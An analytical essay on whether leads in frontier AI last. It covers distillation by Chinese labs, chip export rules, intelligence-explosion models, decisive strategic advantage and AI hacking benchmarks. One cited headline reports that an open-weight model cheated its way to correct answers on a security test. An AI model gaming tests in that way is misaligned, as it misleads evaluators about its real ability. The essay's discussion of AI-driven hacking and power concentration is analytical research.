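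Even if Anthropic completely prevented the copying of Claude, copiers could use another model. Later in October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. DeepSeek released its model on 17 October, about six weeks after OpenAI began rolling out Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) cautions that no public technical evidence supports the report. It adds that Anthropic's restrictions had reportedly pushed the Chinese labs towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. By late November, a source had told Reuters that OpenAI's outputs had also become harder to get and that Moonshot had turned to Google and Meta.

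Distillation will remain possible as long as at least one company sells a model near the frontier without good protection. A developer can also keep its best model off the market. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. But a developer that holds a model back gives up most of the revenue from it.

### Stolen weights and methods

Stealing the weights would give a rival the whole model at once, perhaps before its developer had released it. The thief would still need chips to run it, and would not automatically know how to build the next one. Stolen methods are less immediately useful but could help with every later model, much as spies' reports from the American atomic project saved Soviet scientists some experiments.

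The distillation campaigns are indirect evidence that the Chinese companies did not have Claude's weights in the summer of 2026. A company that had them could have generated its training data on its own machines instead of buying access through thousands of fake accounts. An intelligence service could still have stolen the weights and kept them to itself.

A model's size offers little protection against theft. A model with three trillion parameters would take up about three terabytes at one byte per parameter, and Anthropic describes criminals who took more than a terabyte from a technology provider. AI companies presumably guard their weights better than that provider guarded its data, but they also have to worry about foreign states. Developers can reduce the risk by giving fewer people and machines access to the weights and by watching for large transfers. They have to do this before they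 train an important model, because they cannot recall a stolen copy.

### Chips

A follower that learns everything the leader knows still needs computing power to use it. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, but the restrictions applied to shipments, so Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented foreign chips supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another 22 percent. *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, reported the estimate.

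A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced computing power abroad. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), any data centre in the world now needs a licence to give a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get one. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now require licences too, with exceptions for American companies.

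The rule has gaps. It exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use, and Alibaba and ByteDance, which rent chips for these systems, also build advanced models. The United States still allows limited sales of H200 chips to China under licence, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Mint reports that some small operators may find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China. Only eight American export-control officers worked abroad in 2025, though the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026.

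The catch-up formula can roughly estimate what the rule could achieve. A follower that lost 24 percent of its computing power would reach any given level about two months later at Epoch's rate, and less than a month later at MIRI's highest rate. Losing the smuggled chips as well would raise the delay to between two and four months. These are one-off delays, and the gap would grow year after year only if the controls kept China's computing power growing more slowly than America's. Individual companies may also differ greatly from these averages, since some rent most of the chips they train on.

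China's own chips are the obvious replacement for Nvidia's, but so far they have been a poor one for training. DeepSeek tried to train the successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend processors in 2025, failed even with Huawei's engineers in its offices, and went back to Nvidia's chips, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT is rated at 2 petaflops (quadrillions of operations a second) in its fastest mode, compared with 50 for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when running trained models, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei could partly make up for this by using more chips, if it can manufacture enough.

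### Evidence of delays in autumn 2026

The best evidence that these measures are slowing followers comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters in late November. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date. One of these people partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times. The same person thought the chip rule, which had only just come into force, could push the release into 2027. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models and expects that to become a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. In that case, its next model, Kimi K4, might come out around the middle of 2027.

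Neither company has confirmed any of this. Z.ai's delay has already happened, though a single late model is not unusual in this industry. Moonshot's delay is a forecast of what would happen in a complete cut-off, and the company is looking for capacity in Europe. The new rule applies there too, so large contracts would need a licence. Moonshot has reportedly already dropped a $150 million plan to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and a data-centre operator that supplies Alibaba abandoned a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect.

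Moonshot's October launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence that the distillation defences had not done much by then. By Raschka's count, the model was closer to the frontier when its weights came out in November than earlier Chinese models had been when theirs did. If The Information is right, its developers had switched to distilling a less protected American model. The chip rule will probably matter more, because a company can't get around it by opening accounts with another AI developer. If Washington enforces the rule, it should add a few months to the American lead over China. The release dates of Kimi K4 and GLM-5.5 should be the clearest evidence of whether it has.

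None of this puts more distance between the American companies. The leader's closest competitors can buy the same chips and hire its staff.

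## Whether automated AI research would widen a lead

Automated research might separate companies that buy the same chips and hire from the same pool of people, because a developer with a slightly better model would do slightly better research and so build an even better model. This loop would probably widen the gap in capability. But it would lengthen the lead in time only if the leader had more computing power or another lasting research advantage, and kept enough of its discoveries to itself.

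### When the loop keeps accelerating

The term "recursive self-improvement" is ambiguous. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people use it whenever a model helps to improve the next one, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for progress without any humans. AI companies already have recursive self-improvement in the first sense.

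In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the Forethought researchers Eth and Davidson (2025) worked out when the feedback from AI improving AI would be strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion. They assume that AI can do every task in AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed, so further progress has to come from better software, which includes algorithms, training methods and data. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but improvements get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first.

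Their toy example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1. An unlimited number of them would fit into eight months, though physical limits would stop the process at some point.

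The general condition uses a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is exactly 1, doublings come at a steady pace. If r is 3, each takes 63 percent as long as the last, and progress explodes. If r is 0.7, each takes 35 percent longer, and progress fizzles. A doubling of software here means any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

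Software progress could be fast at first even if it later slowed. Eth and Davidson expect that a company with fully automated research could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, which might cut the time software takes to double to about a month. With an r of 0.7, each doubling would take longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think this is roughly comparable to what frontier AI now gains in a year from software and hardware combined.

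Eth and Davidson's main evidence on r comes from Epoch AI, which compared efficiency gains in image recognition with the growing number of people publishing on it. The median estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson adjust the image-recognition figure upwards to between 1 and 4, because it leaves out new abilities and better ways of using a trained model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites another analysis with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Most of these estimates are above 1, but counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort, and all the estimates come from a period when researchers also had more chips every year.

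### Whether experiments need more chips

The main objection to a software-driven explosion is that AI progress also depends on growth in computing power. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a million automated researchers might achieve little without the chips to run their experiments. If more computing power drove much of the past progress, r is lower than it appears. Eth and Davidson accept this and reduce their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2 when hardware is fixed. They put the chance of an explosion under those conditions at 30 to 60 percent.

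Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can make up for missing chips. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted a model that economists often use for this kind of question. In its standard form, research output R depends on labour L and on computing power for experiments E:

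R = [a·L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here a is the weight on labour, and σ measures how easily labour replaces computing power. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits output no matter how many researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu found in their baseline analysis that labour and computing power are substitutes (σ above 1). When they accounted for the growing size of the best models, they found that the two are complements (σ below 1). Which result applies depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models, and the data don't settle that.

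Eth and Davidson give several reasons why limited computing power might not hold back automated AI research. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Small experiments can also inform large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also catch design flaws before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result was clear, or switch to improvements that need little training.

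The best evidence on the other side is a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses at length. The 2025 study found that algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for frontier ones. Many of the gains therefore appear only at large scale. A developer with a fixed number of chips might find excellent algorithms but lack the computing power to benefit from them. Small experiments would also be a poor guide to what works at the frontier. This makes explosive progress without more chips look less likely, though developers won't stop buying chips when research becomes automated.

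Training the largest models also takes months, and an AI can't use an improvement that exists only in a model still in training. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter runs. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90 percent as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75 percent, they would fit into eight months. On this view, training time would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

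### How strong the loop is now

AI companies now use AI for much of their own work. Anthropic's staff used to copy snippets of code out of chatbots, and later gave whole files to coding agents, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company released its coding agent. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February to roughly $600 in late August, according to an OpenAI chart described by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra.

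These figures measure how much researchers use AI, which can grow much faster than research does. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but some of that may be code nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In an April survey for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers estimated that it made them about four times as productive.

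AI models have had mixed results on tests of research skill. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise software, but often fail at complex debugging. When Anthropic compared choices about what to do next in a research project, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. This is some evidence that AI is getting better at judgment as well as at carrying out instructions.

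Cunningham and colleagues use figures like these to estimate whether the loop can already sustain an acceleration. Progress keeps accelerating, even with no growth in staff or chips, if

a × b × c > 1

where a is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, b is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The ratio a plays the same role as Eth and Davidson's r. The product of b and c measures how much today's AI contributes to research that humans still largely run, which is why r can be above 1 without an explosion being under way.

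Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a is about 1. Epoch AI's data put c at about 6.5. The loop is then strong enough if b is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort per point. To estimate b, Cunningham and colleagues take the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave researchers no help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end. This gives

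b = ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or 9 percent a point, a little over half of what the loop needs.

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, and a gain on engineering tasks overstates the gain in research, which also needs computing power. But 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones. The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in December 2025, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 9 percent. If they improve tenfold, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list, it falls to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain an acceleration. The loop is probably still too weak, but this calculation is much too rough to justify confidence in that conclusion.

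The first acceleration might also be short. AI is best at improving things a computer can check, and some of these have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip is 50 percent efficient, for example, perfecting it can only double the speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model from October 2026, shows another way progress could stall. It treats research as tasks that depend on one another, so the ones only humans can do hold back the rest until AI learns to do them too.

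Forecasters disagree widely about automated AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 percent chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8 percent. These forecasts are compatible, since an AI could build its successor without progress speeding up that much. METR's researchers think that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

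### What speed does to a fixed lead

Suppose that progress does become much faster, and that two developers are equally good at it. The capability gap between them is

gap = 2^(lead time / doubling time)

A six-month lead makes the leader's AI 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every year, 2.8 times if it doubles every four months, and 64 times if it doubles every month.

In an explosion, the gap between the leader and a rival grows quickly. In Eth and Davidson's toy example, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. If a rival has the same chips but starts six months later, the leader has 16 AI researchers when the rival gets its first. Six weeks later the leader has 512, and the rival still has one. But the rival will also have 512 six months after the leader did. If the leader's software then approaches a physical limit, the gap closes again, because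 the rival reaches the same limit six months later. The leader therefore has a few months to use its advantage in a way the rival can't undo.

A leader in automated AI research could have vastly better algorithms than its rivals but only a modest advantage in building factories or weapons. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, while messier fields improve slowly. But they warn that small differences in technical skill between companies or countries could become large differences in power.

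### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a developer could gain a decisive advantage even if progress were gradual and spread across many developers. Some people think this would require a sudden explosion inside one project. Kokotajlo started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

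Kokotajlo argued that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster than it did then, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length, and he thought an AI project could keep one.

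Kokotajlo argued that a project could gain a decisive advantage even if it innovates more slowly than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project can use every public discovery plus the ones it has made and kept secret. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas to work with, so it makes new discoveries fastest and its lead in secrets grows. He put the chance that some project could gain a decisive advantage this way at 30 percent or more.

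In a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo said that he had made a big mistake. He had treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. The two are related by

lead time = unshared ideas / ideas the rival gains per year

A leader with 100 ideas that its rival lacks is a year ahead if the rival gains 100 ideas a year, but only about five weeks ahead if the rival gains 1,000 a year.

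Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep everything secret to identical cars accelerating on an on-ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart when they reach the highway. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas instead come from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly because the car behind covers that distance much faster. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

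He still thinks that a lead of a few months to three years could be decisive if it lasted, and that leads of this length are fairly common. He also guesses that a corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. When a reader suggested that the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he agreed that this could be a better model. Under that model, a lead of 100 secret ideas might be just as useful when it amounts to only five weeks, provided that the leader can act on the ideas in that time.

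### What decides whether the lead grows

Whether automated AI research widens a lead depends on how much of the new research each developer keeps secret and whether the leader does more of it than its rivals. If all developers work in secret with equal resources, the lead stays the same length. If they share most of the extra progress, the lead shrinks. The lead grows if the leader's stock of secret research increases by a larger percentage than its rivals' rate of progress.

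More chips could give the leader that advantage, because automated researchers run on chips and a developer with more of them gets more research labour as well as more experiments. In the toy explosion, ten doublings take about seven and a half months. A rival with half the chips needs about 15, and if it also starts six months late, it finishes more than 13 months behind. The gap would be smaller in practice, because this example assumes that nothing leaks and that neither side adds chips. But it suggests that automated research could widen the American lead over China, which has less computing power, but do little to separate American companies with similar numbers of chips.

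Shared research may also set off an acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI self-improvement with a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. If the number is above 1, an improvement leads to larger improvements in later generations of AI, and if it is below 1, the effects die away. The number can be above 1 for the whole field but below 1 for every developer, because developers benefit from each other's discoveries. Such an acceleration would act like Kokotajlo's wind. A developer that withdrew to protect its secrets would still have whatever the others published, but withholding its own work might slow the whole field, itself included.

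Automation could also make research more secret. If AI made most discoveries inside one company, fewer people would know about each one and be able to pass it on. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that leaks and spying would not speed up 10 to 100 times along with research, because they depend on people and institutions that change slowly. After his correction, he still thought this would help the leader, but he was unsure whether it would outweigh the tendency of leads to shrink. But one stolen model could undo a lot of that secrecy. The share of progress that stays private will probably rise, but nobody has measured it even for today's research.

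### Building on the leader's model

A rival might also benefit from the leader's automated research by renting the resulting model. Suppose the leader's AI designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and the leader sells access to this third model. A rival can use it to do AI research and try to build the fourth. The rival avoids the cost of developing the earlier models, and if it works faster than the leader from there, it could even take the lead. This goes further than distillation because the rented model helps invent something new instead of transferring its existing capabilities.

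To keep rivals from using its best models for AI research, the leader could reserve them for its own researchers and sell weaker general models, specialised models that are no good at AI research, or products that its AI has made. It could also limit how much each customer can use a model, which would hinder rivals because automated research takes a great deal of computing power. Terms of service that forbid customers from building competing models would be harder to enforce, because much of AI research looks like ordinary programming.

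Withholding models protects the lead only while the leader can afford the lost revenue. Rivals that sell their best models may catch up by spending more on chips. Kokotajlo originally argued that investors, a parent company or a government could fund a project for about five years without sales. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment already pays for most of AI companies' spending, which makes this more believable. But those investors expect future sales, so a company that stopped selling its best models would have to convince them that the wait was worth it, while a government project would not.

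## Whether today's catch-up record predicts leads after transformative AI

People who doubt that a lead in AI could last usually argue that, because followers have matched each leading model within months since 2023, a follower will also match the first transformative AI within months. Arbel and Tokson rely on a similar argument when they predict that rivals would soon catch up with a leader whose AI improves itself.

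The catch-up record survived one big change of method, when reasoning models arrived and DeepSeek took only four months to produce its own. That is some reason to expect it to survive another. But people did most of the research throughout those years, and nobody has yet seen a follower chase a leader whose AI does the research. The prediction therefore depends on whether the causes of past catch-up would still operate. It assumes that:

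1. leaders keep selling their best systems
2. people carry ideas from one company to another
3. followers can get enough computing power
4. the frontier advances no faster than followers can copy it.

### What automated research would do to each assumption

Automated research would give leaders a stronger reason to stop selling their models, since rivals could use them to build better ones, but leaders would still lose revenue by stopping. If the runner-up is only weeks behind and sells a model that is nearly as good, a leader that stops selling loses customers and protects very little. Leaders will probably keep selling while the race is close. They are more likely to stop once they are well ahead, or once a government pays them to, and this would extend an already long lead.

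Automation would do more to weaken the flow of ideas through people, because fewer people would know about each discovery and leaks would still spread at human speed. If research ran 100 times faster than it does now, a secret that took six months to reach a rival would be worthless by then.

But followers would also have AI, and copying is research with hints. AI is already good at working from hints in hacking. A published security fix reveals roughly where the flaw is, and Epoch AI found in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a cheaper case. Anthropic gave a smaller version of the model public information about two flaws, one of them in Chrome, and the model combined them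 into an attack for $20.40, using eight hours of its own time and 20 minutes of a person's. A fix is a much more precise hint than a product demonstration, so copying a training method would be harder. Still, AI can clearly speed up a step that used to take skilled people a long time.

AI might speed up spying as well, though the leader would have the better AI for defence. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test by a security company, reports that OpenAI's model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but could not break into fully hardened targets. If that pattern holds, a leader could keep its secrets by securing its systems carefully, but would lose them faster than before if it didn't.

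Automated research would make a shortage of chips more damaging to followers, though it wouldn't take away the computing power they have, because the AI systems doing the research would run on chips. A leader with better algorithms would also get more out of each chip and could afford to outbid its rivals for new ones. American companies can all buy chips today, and most of their record of catching up with each other quickly depends on that access. China's access is already shrinking for political reasons, so Chinese companies may be unable to buy the chips they need to catch up even before anyone automates research.

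Whether the leader can advance faster than followers can copy depends mostly on how good the followers' AI is. Suppose a follower now needs seven months to match an advance, three to learn how it was done and four to do the work. If AI makes research ten times faster for everyone but learning how an advance was done still takes three months, the follower needs 3.4 months. The lead time falls by about half, but the leader now makes 34 months' worth of today's progress in that time, so the follower is almost five times as far behind in capability.

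A follower without comparable AI would do much worse. If the leader made ten advances a month and the follower could reproduce only one, the backlog would grow by nine a month and the lead would keep getting longer. A follower several months behind in an intelligence explosion could easily be in this position, and it could clear the backlog only once the leader's progress slowed.

Today's catch-up record is a fairly good guide to leads between companies with similar chips and similar AI, but a poor one to how long a follower with fewer chips and weaker AI would take to catch up.

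### Claude Mythos Preview

AI companies have already restricted some of their best models, which partly tests what happens when leaders stop selling them. Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after spending 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's systems. It announced the model on 7 April but kept it off general sale, largely because of its hacking skills. About 50 organisations that maintain important software got access through Project Glasswing, but only for cybersecurity. They included Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI, according to mythos.one, a personal site about the models. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries.

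The general public could buy most of the other abilities about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, while only trusted partners got Mythos 5, which lacked the relevant safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same arrangement for its autumn models. The hacking skills remain restricted, so if withholding a model slows followers down, the effect should be easiest to see in hacking.

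OpenAI caught up almost immediately. AISI tested both companies' models on its simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. In the first results, reported by The Decoder, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on short expert-level tasks, with an average pass rate of 71.4 percent against 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

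In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's April result. By then, AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer version was better than GPT-5.5. But it was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence that it was ahead. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on the 32-step attack, according to The Decoder.

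This tells us little about whether followers can catch up, because OpenAI wasn't following Anthropic. AISI dates both models to April, so OpenAI must have been developing GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it can hardly have copied a model it couldn't use. Two companies with similar staff, chips and methods reached about the same level at about the same time. They would have done so whether or not Anthropic sold its model, so the result isn't evidence of whether withholding a model protects a lead. The companies are also close largely because of years of shared papers and people changing jobs, and they might not stay close if that exchange stopped. Better evidence would come from a developer that was clearly behind, had no access to the restricted model and matched it anyway.

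### A follower without access

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 comes closest to such a case. Z.ai launched it on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and had trained it by having it practise hacking in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic then compared the two models on ExploitBench, where models try to build working attacks on the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

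Few people expected this so soon. Epoch AI had put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, so a follower six months behind the trend would have needed about a year to match it. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 arrived in ten weeks. In July, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, still looked weak. CAISI scored it at 32 percent on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76 percent (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

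GLM-5.3 did less well on broader tests. It lagged by six to seven months on Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests, which, counted back from its launch, puts it level with models from before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It completed three of 13 scenarios in which Irregular had it plan and carry out whole attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model, but closed models had begun to show similar abilities with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 was also well behind Mythos 5 at building attacks, scoring 54.4 percent on ExploitBench compared with 78 percent for Mythos 5, according to Z.ai's own figures in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

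The ExploitBench match may partly reflect memorization. The benchmark uses publicly known flaws, and a later model's training data is more likely to include information about them. In a separate bug-finding test, Irregular found that memorized code had contributed to about 80 percent of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined, though closed models also draw on memorized code. Anthropic, which ran the comparison, sells closed models, so it has reasons to stress the dangers of open weights but also had a commercial reason not to flatter a competitor.

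Z.ai probably matched Mythos Preview at one important part of hacking in about four months, though it remained behind at carrying out whole attacks. Four months is roughly the usual lag, and withholding the model didn't visibly lengthen it. But Anthropic helped followers in other ways. Z.ai knew from the announcement what was possible. According to Anthropic, Z.ai had also used other Claude models to write training tasks and grade answers, and from June it could buy access to Fable 5. It lacked access only to Mythos Preview, the model that could have taught it the most about hacking.

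Mythos Preview also came from human-led research. Anthropic attributes the model's unusually large gains to "factors other than AI-accelerated R&D", though with less confidence than for any earlier model. GLM-5.3 is therefore decent evidence that withholding one skill does little by itself to preserve a lead, but very weak evidence about a leader that withholds everything while its AI does the research.

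### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could become a better test, because it seems to be a large step up. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI later confirmed that it had, meaning that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The general rollout began in early September. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the public version will not build even demonstration attacks, and OpenAI plans to offer the fuller abilities to vetted users through its Daybreak programme.

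Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in the same part of Chrome that had become public more recently. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded in all the tasks on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models did about the same at avoiding detection, at 52 and 51 percent.

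There is no good evidence yet that anyone has matched the restricted abilities. By November, Fable 5.2 led Astra on two coding tests in Anthropic's own comparison, by 49.1 percent to 42.8 percent and 69.9 percent to 65.5 percent. But these tests measure general skills that OpenAI sells, and Anthropic is nearly OpenAI's equal. The comparison also lists hacking benchmark scores of 76.3 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 61 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but these can't be compared because they come from different sets of tasks.

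It is too early to conclude much from this. If a Chinese developer took as long to match Astra's hacking ability as Z.ai took to match Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, it would do so around 10 January 2027. The new American chip rule would make a later match harder to interpret, because the delay might come from a lack of computing power.

### Signs that the record no longer applies

How long companies use a model internally before releasing it is one sign of whether the old pattern still holds. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before the first partners got access, and OpenAI was evaluating Astra at least four weeks before its rollout. Delays like these fit the old pattern, and both companies gave safety reasons for them. A delay of a year, with the model doing research inside the company throughout, would not fit, and lags calculated from release dates would miss most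 of the lead. Release dates already hide some progress. AISI found that the newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the one it had tested weeks earlier. Outsiders know when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview only because the company published the date, so this sign is useful only if developers keep disclosing such dates.

Growing lags would be another sign, but only between developers with similar computing power. A longer Chinese lag in 2027 might just mean that the chip rule was working. If one American company steadily increased its lead over rivals with as many chips, that would be much harder to explain without a research advantage the rivals couldn't copy. One long lead wouldn't be enough evidence, since GPT-4 led for about a year and competitors still caught up. A wider gap in ability wouldn't be enough either if the lag in months stayed the same, because that would mean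 progress had sped up and followers were keeping pace.

It would be more worrying if a leader demonstrated a new ability and well-equipped followers still couldn't reproduce it long after their usual lag. If several companies failed, that would suggest that seeing a product was no longer enough to help them work out how to build it, perhaps because the method depended on a long series of private discoveries.

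Companies' reports on automated research could give an earlier warning. Anthropic tracks whether AI has sped up research enough to compress two years of progress into one, and concluded that Mythos Preview had not done so. If one developer reached that point and its rivals soon did too, leads might stay as short as they are now. If rivals with similar chips were still far from it six months later, past catch-up times would be a bad guide to how long the lead would last.

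## Whether a technical lead becomes lasting commercial dominance

A developer whose rivals catch up within months could still dominate its market if it used those months to win customers who stayed. Pioneers in many industries have hoped for this, and most lost the lead. AI developers have far more capital than those pioneers had, but they have to replace their main product several times a year.

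### Why arriving first can pay

Developing a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest development cost per customer. If development costs $10 billion, a developer that sells 10 quadrillion tokens has to recover $1 on each million tokens, while one that sells a tenth as many has to recover $10. The first developer gets this advantage only if its early customers stay while the market grows.

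Early customers show the first developer where its model fails, which later entrants have to find out for themselves or copy. Customers may stay because of switching costs, such as the work of connecting another company's model to their records. Network effects could also keep them, but Arbel and Tokson are probably right that AI has few, since a chatbot doesn't become much more useful to someone when a friend uses it too. The first developer can also sign long contracts for scarce inputs, such as chips and electricity, before its rivals need them.

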